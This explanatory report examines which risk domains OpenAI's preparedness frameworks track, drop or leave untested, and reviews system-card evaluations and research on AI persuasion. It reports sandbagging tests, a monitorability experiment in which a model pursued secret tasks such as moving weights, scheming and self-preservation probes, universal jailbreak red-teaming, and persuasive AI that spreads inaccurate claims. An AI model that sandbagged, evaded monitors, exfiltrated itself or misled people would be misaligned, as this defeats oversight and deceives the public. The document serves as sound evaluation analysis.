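# Risk domains dropped or never tested in AI developers' preparedness frameworks

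## How a risk domain enters or leaves a developer's framework

A preparedness framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out which severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI published an early example, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meta's is its Frontier AI Framework. Each developer writes its own framework, runs or commissions the tests, and can rewrite the framework later.

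Every framework lists a few risk domains, which are classes of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattack. Thresholds, required tests and conditions on release apply only to the domains on that list. When OpenAI rewrote its list in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons and some forms of autonomous action to a status that requires no test before a release.

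### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) describes the process in the most detail. The process starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. In biology, the threat model is roughly that an AI model gives a person with a basic technical background enough help to make a known pathogen they couldn't have made otherwise.

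OpenAI derives two capability thresholds, High and Critical, from the threat model. They describe what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become real. A High capability significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a route with no ready precedent.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every covered model, including every frontier model it plans to release. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would seek the same advantages. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation.

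The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group considers the scores, but they don't determine its decision. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and the group reviews a second report on whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

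OpenAI went through the whole sequence with its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The threat models included a self-spreading attack on a widely used system and a break-in at international financial systems with losses in the billions. One criterion in the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. Astra did well on these too, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

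In the expert-led work that followed, Astra tried to attack a hardened browser, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. The supervising experts were not allowed to give Astra any ideas, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the commercial product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

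On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. Version 2 calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The tests still slowed the company's work and changed what it shipped. No rule obliges OpenAI to begin this process for a domain outside the list.

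### The four categories of 2023 and where they went

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each category had a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical.

On the persuasion scale, a model at Medium could write as persuasively as a typical op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A model at High would match a "country-wide change agent", someone able to sway national elections, and one at Critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. On the model autonomy scale, Medium included chaining actions and acquiring resources, such as renting a server. Critical covered a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild, steal its own weights (the files that make up the trained model), or conduct AI research with no human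 involved.

OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or below in every category with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored High or below. It therefore could not have released a model that still scored High on persuasion after safeguards, even if the model posed no biological risk. OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

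Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced this list with three Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every covered release, and five Research Categories, which it studies.

| Domain in December 2023 | Place in version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category: Cybersecurity |
| Biological and chemical threats | Tracked Category: Biological and Chemical |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category: Nuclear and Radiological |
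| Model autonomy: AI research and self-improvement | Tracked Category: AI Self-improvement |
| Model autonomy: long sequences of independent action | Research Category: Long-range Autonomy |
| Model autonomy: survival and self-copying | Research Category: Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| No category of its own | Research Category: Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) |
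| No category of its own; deception tests belonged to persuasion | Research Category: Undermining Safeguards |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, described the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. That is partly accurate, since the new version gave AI self-improvement its own category and named sandbagging for the first time. But it also split two of the old categories, keeping required measurement for one part of each and dropping it for the rest. OpenAI dropped required measurement for nuclear weapons because, in its view, nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

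Persuasion was the only domain OpenAI dropped entirely, saying that it did not fit the new criteria. In 2023, OpenAI had placed its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. Version 2 includes social engineering in the definition of Long-range Autonomy and deception in the definition of Undermining Safeguards, where both count as means to some other harm.

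### The severe-harm bar and the five criteria

Version 2 covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A fraud ring that used a model to empty ten thousand pension accounts would fall well below that threshold. OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other safety measures, and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

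A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI says it drew up partly under the influence of Meta's framework. Biological weapons illustrate them well:

- Plausible: it must be possible to trace a causal path from the model to the harm. A novice whose virus culture keeps dying asks a model why, corrects the mistake, and ends up with a usable pathogen.
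- Measurable: a test must exist, or be possible to build, whose results closely track the danger. OpenAI gives its models 322 virology troubleshooting questions and compares their scores with those of practising virologists.
- Severe: the harm must be able to reach the bar. A deliberate epidemic could. The poisoning of one household could not.
- Net new: people could not already have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021. An amateur doing what once took a trained team would qualify, while bulk spam would not.
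- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or no feasible remedy exists. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, whereas a website can delete a flood of fake reviews.

Since a domain has to meet all five criteria, it can be excluded for very different reasons. A domain that fails "severe" has been judged not dangerous enough, but one that fails "measurable" may go without required testing only because nobody has yet built a good test, and it may be as dangerous as any Tracked Category. The "net new" criterion compares the risk with a world without frontier AI, which usefully prevents OpenAI from dropping a domain on the argument that other companies' models already offer the same help.

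The criteria also leave room for discretion. OpenAI says only that it "may decide" to monitor a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm. It says it takes advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, but the company makes the decision itself.

### What Research status requires

For each Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model further, advancing the science of measurement, investing in rigorous tests, and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible". It will also review each category periodically. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether to recommend changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. The section sets no deadlines.

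The commitments do not include a test before each release. Research Categories have no High or Critical threshold, so no result in one of them can block a release by itself. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations with major releases for "each Tracked Category" but does not mention the others. Where version 2 says what would follow from a worrying discovery, it does so under the heading "potential response". For self-replication, the response is to make the domain a Tracked Category, and for nuclear weapons it is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

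Some of the five categories are there for reasons other than the lack of a good test. OpenAI explains that some capabilities do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards that the Tracked Categories depend on. For example, a model that sandbags by deliberately failing a biology test harms nobody by doing so, but it makes the test result useless.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman called the new categories a good idea and version 2's structure more sensible than version 1's, but found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure the new categories. His concern is greatest for Long-range Autonomy. Under version 2, a model that has this ability and is also High in a Tracked Category may need a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. That requirement depends on a measurement that OpenAI has not promised to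 make. OpenAI can still test a Research Category and publish the results, but readers have to check each system card to find out whether it did.

### Four ways to go without an adequate test

A risk domain can end up without an adequate test in four conditions, and the remedy is different for each.

A risk domain may be missing from a framework because the developer removed it. Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework set thresholds for persuasion and included it in the rule for releasing models. OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political manipulation, investigates influence operations and says that it continues to study how persuasive its models are, but its framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability that would hold a model back.

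It may be named without a required test, which is the position of the five Research Categories.

A risk domain may be tested so thinly that the tests could miss the danger. For example, chemical weapons share a Tracked Category with biological weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it uses their results for the whole category. All eight current tests that OpenAI lists for Astra in this category are biological. This has little practical effect as long as OpenAI applies its High safeguards to biology and chemistry together. It would matter more for a model that was much more skilled in chemistry than in biology.

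Finally, a domain may never have been listed. This is the hardest case to notice, because no earlier version includes the domain and no change log records its removal. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" so that it could add categories. Version 2 dropped that search. Stein-Perlman, a critic of the company, welcomed the change, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the idea had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

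In all four conditions, readers can easily mistake silence for good news. Astra's result in AI self-improvement is limited evidence that the model was not yet dangerous in this way. OpenAI gave the model 41 bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the level that OpenAI had set as a sign of High capability. Without a capability test, there is no evidence about a domain in either direction, so a missing rating should not count as a low one.

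OpenAI's 2023 scale made it easier to tell a domain that had been measured from one that had not, because "Low" was itself a rating. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in 2025, saying they had played no operational role. Since then, neither a domain that OpenAI measured and found below High nor one it never measured has carried a warning label. A reassuring score is also never final, because OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better tools or prompts may bring out more.

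### The version in force in December 2026

Version 2 was still in force at the start of December 2026, although OpenAI had said it would change it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, OpenAI called in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and said it would "evolve" the document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewriting was already under way. The plans OpenAI described concern monitoring,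 alignment and security during training, and do not name any risk domain to add or restore.

OpenAI had not published a third version by early December. In version 2, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not commit to doing so. Astra reached Critical and went on sale under version 2. When OpenAI rated the model in September, it used the 2025 wording of the Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" where the 2023 wording referred to all software projects.

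The list of domains has also stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, lists the same three Tracked Categories as in April 2025, but the ratings within them have risen. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reproduces OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a level that no model released by OpenAI had reached before.

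## What OpenAI's system cards have tested since April 2025

OpenAI does not have to test models in its five Research Categories before a release, but it can report on a category in a system card section headed "Research Category Update". The cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, published between August 2025 and July 2026, all have an update on sandbagging. Only the GPT-5.6 card has one on Undermining Safeguards. None of the five cards has an update on Long-range Autonomy, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, or Nuclear and Radiological.

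### Each release, domain by domain

The headings understate the testing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, a judgement on whether the model could copy itself and survive unaided appears in the section on AI self-improvement. The table therefore also counts tests that appear in other chapters or come from outside evaluators. Its entries have these meanings:

- Threshold: OpenAI compared the results with its High or Critical level.
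- Update: the domain has a Research Category update of its own.
- Elsewhere: a test of the domain appears under another heading.
- Partly: a test under another heading covers some of the domain.
- None: the card contains no test of the domain.

| Domain | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
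| Cybersecurity | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI Self-improvement | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Sandbagging | Update | Update | Update | Update | Elsewhere |
| Undermining Safeguards | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No update | Update | Elsewhere |
| Long-range Autonomy | Elsewhere | Partly | No update | Partly | Partly |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Elsewhere | None | No update | None | Partly |
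| Nuclear and Radiological | Elsewhere | None | No update | None | Not in chapters 4–9 |
| Persuasion (outside the framework) | Elsewhere | None | No update | None | Not in chapters 4–9 |

For GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, "no update" is based on the contents pages, so the cards may still report a test under another heading. Chapters 4 to 9 of the Astra card, which come before the Preparedness chapter, cover topics from general model safety to alignment and monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour).

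OpenAI has changed the tests behind the first three rows a good deal, though the rows look uniform. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes a self-improvement test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It asks a model to diagnose 20 real problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. GPT-5 had scored 2%, and the best model by December 2025 scored 8%. OpenAI dropped the test in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. This makes the low scores weaker evidence that the models lacked this ability.

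Tests also stop being informative once models master them. OpenAI moved to a harder set of hacking challenges for GPT-5.6 because its models had solved most of the old ones. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three that it considered more relevant to real threats. OpenAI has to maintain its tests for tracked domains because it must rate the next model too, and it cannot do so with a broken or saturated test.

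### Tests under other headings

GPT-5 has the widest coverage of any model in the table, largely because two outside groups tested it. METR, a research nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, spent three weeks on what OpenAI called risks from autonomy. It reached conclusions about replication, sabotage of AI development, and whether the model could mislead researchers about its own abilities.

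The entries on persuasion and nuclear weapons are based on tests of GPT-5 by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. More than 70 of its specialists took part, and automated tools added almost a million hostile conversations. The tests covered 18 harm areas, including persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft's main conclusion was that GPT-5 was qualitatively safer than its predecessor o3 in these areas, partly because it refused dangerous requests more reliably. This provides little evidence about capability, because refusals don't show how persuasive the model could be or how much it knows about enriching uranium. The card has no separate score for persuasion or nuclear weapons.

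Coverage narrowed with GPT-5.2. Its only Research Category update is a single paragraph headed "Sandbagging", which also covers strategic deception, scheming and sabotage more broadly. The paragraph summarizes work by Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models. Apollo also looked for self-preservation, which concerns what a model is inclined to do. The replication category also covers whether a model could survive and copy itself if it tried.

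The closest thing to a test of long-range autonomy for GPT-5.2 is in the cybersecurity section. OpenAI had the model attack nine simulated computer networks, each requiring a chain of steps such as stealing a password and using it to reach another machine. The model succeeded in six. The networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt it.

The tests of GPT-5.6 were longer versions of the same exercise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. OpenAI ran multi-day searches for software flaws. In both cases people chose the target, and in OpenAI's searches they also redirected the work over time. Long-range Autonomy, as the framework defines it, concerns a model that reaches a harmful result without such direction, so these tests cover only part of it.

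With Astra, OpenAI did much more of this testing itself. In one experiment, it built isolated copies of some of its internal services and gave Astra a coding task along with a secret one, such as transferring protected model weights or launching an unapproved version of a model. OpenAI then checked whether its monitors detected the secret task. The experiment is directly relevant to Undermining Safeguards and partly relevant to replication, since a model would need to move its weights and start running somewhere else to copy itself. OpenAI also instructed Astra to fail capability tests on purpose, to see whether it could do so without being detected. The system card describes both experiments in its monitorability chapter, not its Preparedness chapter.

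### How effort is divided in the GPT-5.6 card

The 80-page card for GPT-5.6 allows the clearest comparison between Tracked and Research Categories, because it has two Research Category updates and the most detailed contents page. The three Tracked Categories take up about 33 pages, divided almost equally, while the two Research Categories take up about three pages in total.

| Domain | Pages | OpenAI's own tests | Outside evaluators |
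|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | 33–44 | 7 | SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | 44–55 | 6 | Irregular, UK AISI |
| AI Self-improvement | 55–66 | 5 | METR |
| Undermining Safeguards | 66–68 | 0 | UK AISI |
| Sandbagging | 68–69 | 0 | Apollo Research |

Page counts exaggerate the difference in some ways. The 33 pages include 26 figures, while the three pages have none. OpenAI also repeats its descriptions of the biological tests almost word for word from card to card. A short passage can also summarize a lot of work. For GPT-5, OpenAI used one brief section to report on 26 evaluations that Apollo ran in more than 180 test environments, collecting over 4,600 samples.

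The GPT-5.6 card also has a 17-page alignment chapter, which is relevant to Undermining Safeguards. OpenAI replayed real coding sessions from inside the company to see how often the model would overstep its instructions. It also tested whether a monitor could detect misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and whether the model could alter that reasoning on request. The card has no pages on replication, nuclear weapons or persuasion.

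A better measure of depth is whether a reader can trace a rating back to test results, which is mostly possible in biology. In the virology troubleshooting test, the model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Sol scored 55.5%. In another test, the model receives data on how well 5,000 variants of a viral shell package their contents, then predicts the results for 1,000 more. Sol's predictions correlated with the real results at 0.529, below the warning line of 0.600. The GPT-5.6 models passed the warning line on three of the four tests for High and none of the three for Critical, and OpenAI rated them High.

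In the sandbagging update, OpenAI reports that Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly and found that its accuracy did not drop. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions or say how large a drop would have been worrying, so readers of the card can't judge how good Apollo's testing was.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. That reasoning often included remarks that the model might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

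### What 700,000 GPU-hours paid for

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, the largest figure for effort in the GPT-5.6 card. That equals about 80 years of running a single chip. OpenAI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, but the rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

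OpenAI used all of this compute to test safeguards in domains where it had already decided that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and none of it to measure what the model can do. The card gives no compute figure for the capability tests or for the Research Categories, so readers can't compare the compute used on tracked and untracked domains. The 700,000 hours do show how resources follow a rating. Once OpenAI had rated biology and cybersecurity High, its framework required safeguards there, a requirement that a domain without thresholds never triggers, and OpenAI then had a reason to attack those safeguards at scale.

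Even within cybersecurity, compute is a weak guide to how deep the testing went. UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. They had unusual access, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

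### When a card leaves a domain out

The opening page of the GPT-5.6 card gives the model's ratings in the three Tracked Categories and states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That statement covers only the risks that come with the High ratings in biology and cybersecurity, though a hurried reader could take it to cover every severe risk.

A domain that the card omits may still have been tested. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and published its own report. OpenAI's summary of that report includes METR's judgement that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it gives no verdict on replication, although OpenAI had given one for GPT-5. A reader cannot tell from the card alone whether METR or OpenAI left the question out.

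METR's 2025 conclusions about GPT-5 are also weak evidence about models from 2026. METR expected them to hold for some further incremental development, such as another improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, but models have advanced a good deal since then. In August 2025, GPT-5's main reasoning model could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints. By July 2026, Sol could complete UK AISI's 32-step attack in seven attempts out of ten. The two exercises differ, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but the gap is large.

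Finally, OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish, because some material could help an attacker. It withheld details of the most dangerous biological scenarios from the GPT-5.6 card for the same reason, but it did disclose that it had developed four and shared them with selected outside parties. It did not confirm in the card that it had done any work on replication or nuclear weapons. OpenAI could clarify this without revealing anything sensitive by adding one line per Research Category to each card, stating whether it tested the domain, skipped it or is withholding the results.

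## Persuasion: removed from OpenAI's framework in 2025

Until early 2025, OpenAI rated its models on persuasion as well as on biology and hacking. It rated GPT-4o, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, the highest level its framework allowed for release, so the rating did not block their release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Outside researchers have since run much larger experiments than any in those models' system cards, and found that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters.

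### The tests OpenAI ran

In 2023 OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could produce cheaply. Changing someone's mind usually takes work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. A model at Medium, the op-ed level, would be like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

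The scale had a wide gap between Medium, the level of a typical person, and High, the level of someone able to sway a country. It had no level for a model as persuasive as champion debaters, experienced fundraisers or good campaign staff, all of whom persuade better than a typical person but few of whom could sway a country.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could persuade people and reported the results in its *GPT-4o system card* in August 2024. For text, it compared the effect of GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations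 with humans. A week later, the effects were close to zero.

OpenAI rated persuasion risk Low for GPT-4o's voice mode and just inside Medium for its text mode, using thresholds it had set in advance. The model's overall rating matched its highest category score, and it scored Low in every other category, so persuasion alone made it a Medium-risk model.

OpenAI used different tests in early 2025, and its *o3-mini system card* describes four of them. One, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had its models reply to old posts, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these replies and of real human answers from 1 to 5. In another test, people chose between two short political messages from different models, as if reading them on social media. The production version of GPT-4o beat o3-mini in this test.

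The other two were games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o working out what the word is. OpenAI used the games again the following month, for the *deep research system card* and the *GPT-4.5 system card*.

| Model | ChangeMyView, percentile among human replies | MakeMePay, conversations ending in payment | MakeMeSay, games won | Rating |
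|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (before safety measures, in the two games) | 80th–90th | 79% | 73% | Medium |
| Deep research (without web browsing, in the two games) | 80th–90th | 36% | 24% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Not among its tests | 57% | 72% | Medium |

GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars, so it collected payments more often than deep research but took less money in total. On ChangeMyView, none of OpenAI's models scored well above the 95th percentile, which OpenAI would have required to call a model clearly superhuman.

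Over these six months, OpenAI gradually stopped testing persuasion on people. It measured whether GPT-4o changed people's opinions. The ChangeMyView test measured how persuasive a reply seemed to a rater, who might not have held the opposing view. For GPT-4.5, the only target was another AI model, GPT-4o, and tactics that work on it may not work on a person.

OpenAI recognised part of the problem in both February cards, saying it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how a campaign personalises, distributes and presents its content over time. The influence operations it had found on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass campaigns, which is reasonable for that product but doesn't apply to a fast, cheap chatbot.

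### OpenAI's reasons and the reactions

No new persuasion test followed the removal. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under version 2 of the framework, rates the models only in the three Tracked Categories.

OpenAI said in version 2 that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and also argued that many of the risks need solutions across society. It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI itself would rely on rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, instead of a threshold.

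Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, mostly described the change. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage guidelines, and said AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

Others objected to the removal. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be a grave danger to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies dropping a risk just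 as their systems approach it. OpenAI's published scores offer little support for that worry, since all the models it compared on ChangeMyView fell in the same band, but they are also poor evidence against it because the tests had changed.

One AI safety researcher, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, found the change reasonable. He thought that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion and that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. He also considered it less well defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and less clearly harmful. This last point is strong, because talking someone out of a conspiracy theory takes much the same ability as talking them into it, whereas instructions for enhancing a pathogen have far fewer innocent uses.

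### How far models change political views

The largest experiments appeared three months after the removal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

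Hackenburg and colleagues also studied what makes a model persuasive. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that they assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The more persuasive version dates from 27 March 2025, 19 days before OpenAI published version 2 of its framework. These findings fit Bogen's worry better than the official scores do. They also mean that a developer can't infer how persuasive a model is from its size or from the score of an earlier version with the same name.

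Personalisation, one of the factors that OpenAI thought its tests had missed, had little effect here, as giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence had a larger effect, but the facts it gave were often wrong. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive set-ups, which combined the best model, instructions and training, shifted people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

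These experiments did not show how AI compares with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested that in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later round added professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

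| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured against those of people who had a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

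Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

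The effect also extends to behaviour. In the last study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. It counted a petition as signed only if the participant completed every step.

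Most of the change in attitudes wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude studies responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

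A serious limitation of all these experiments is that the participants had agreed to talk as part of an online study. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot run by a stranger. A campaign that used these models would still have to get people's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

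### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The experiments help to narrow it down.

Persuasion probably meets the "plausible" criterion, though its route to severe harm is less direct than a cyberattack's. A hostile government could use chatbots to turn people against a vaccine during an epidemic, for example, and thousands could die. Every step has a precedent in human propaganda.

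There is also a good case that persuasion meets the "net new" criterion. Propaganda is ancient, but nobody with the tools of 2021 could hold a million conversations at once and argue better than a champion debater in each. Whether doing so would produce a new outcome depends on whether a million people would keep talking.

Whether persuasion risk is "measurable" is harder to judge. Researchers can now measure the effect of one conversation well, and can compare models from different companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the same design to test models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and included videos of human advocates as a comparison. But as OpenAI pointed out in February 2025, the effect of one conversation is only part of the potential for severe harm. Nobody has measured what a sustained campaign would do to a country,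 and it would be unethical to run an experiment to find out.

Studies with thousands of participants are also expensive and don't fit OpenAI's routine of automated tests, but a cheaper screening test may be possible. In the 2026 experiments, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. A model can count the claims, since GPT-4o's counts in the 2025 study correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. OpenAI could count claims for each release and recruit human participants only when the number jumped. This method would miss some dangers, since earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

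Measurability can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with self-replication. OpenAI probably did not think persuasion could lead to severe harm as it defines the term.

That definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a foreign government swung an election with chatbots, the result would count only if it went on to cause something like a war or a financial crisis. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had justified the High threshold for persuasion by the effect a model at that level could have on elections and democratic outcomes. By 2025 OpenAI had stopped counting political damage as a harm in itself, although models had not become less persuasive.

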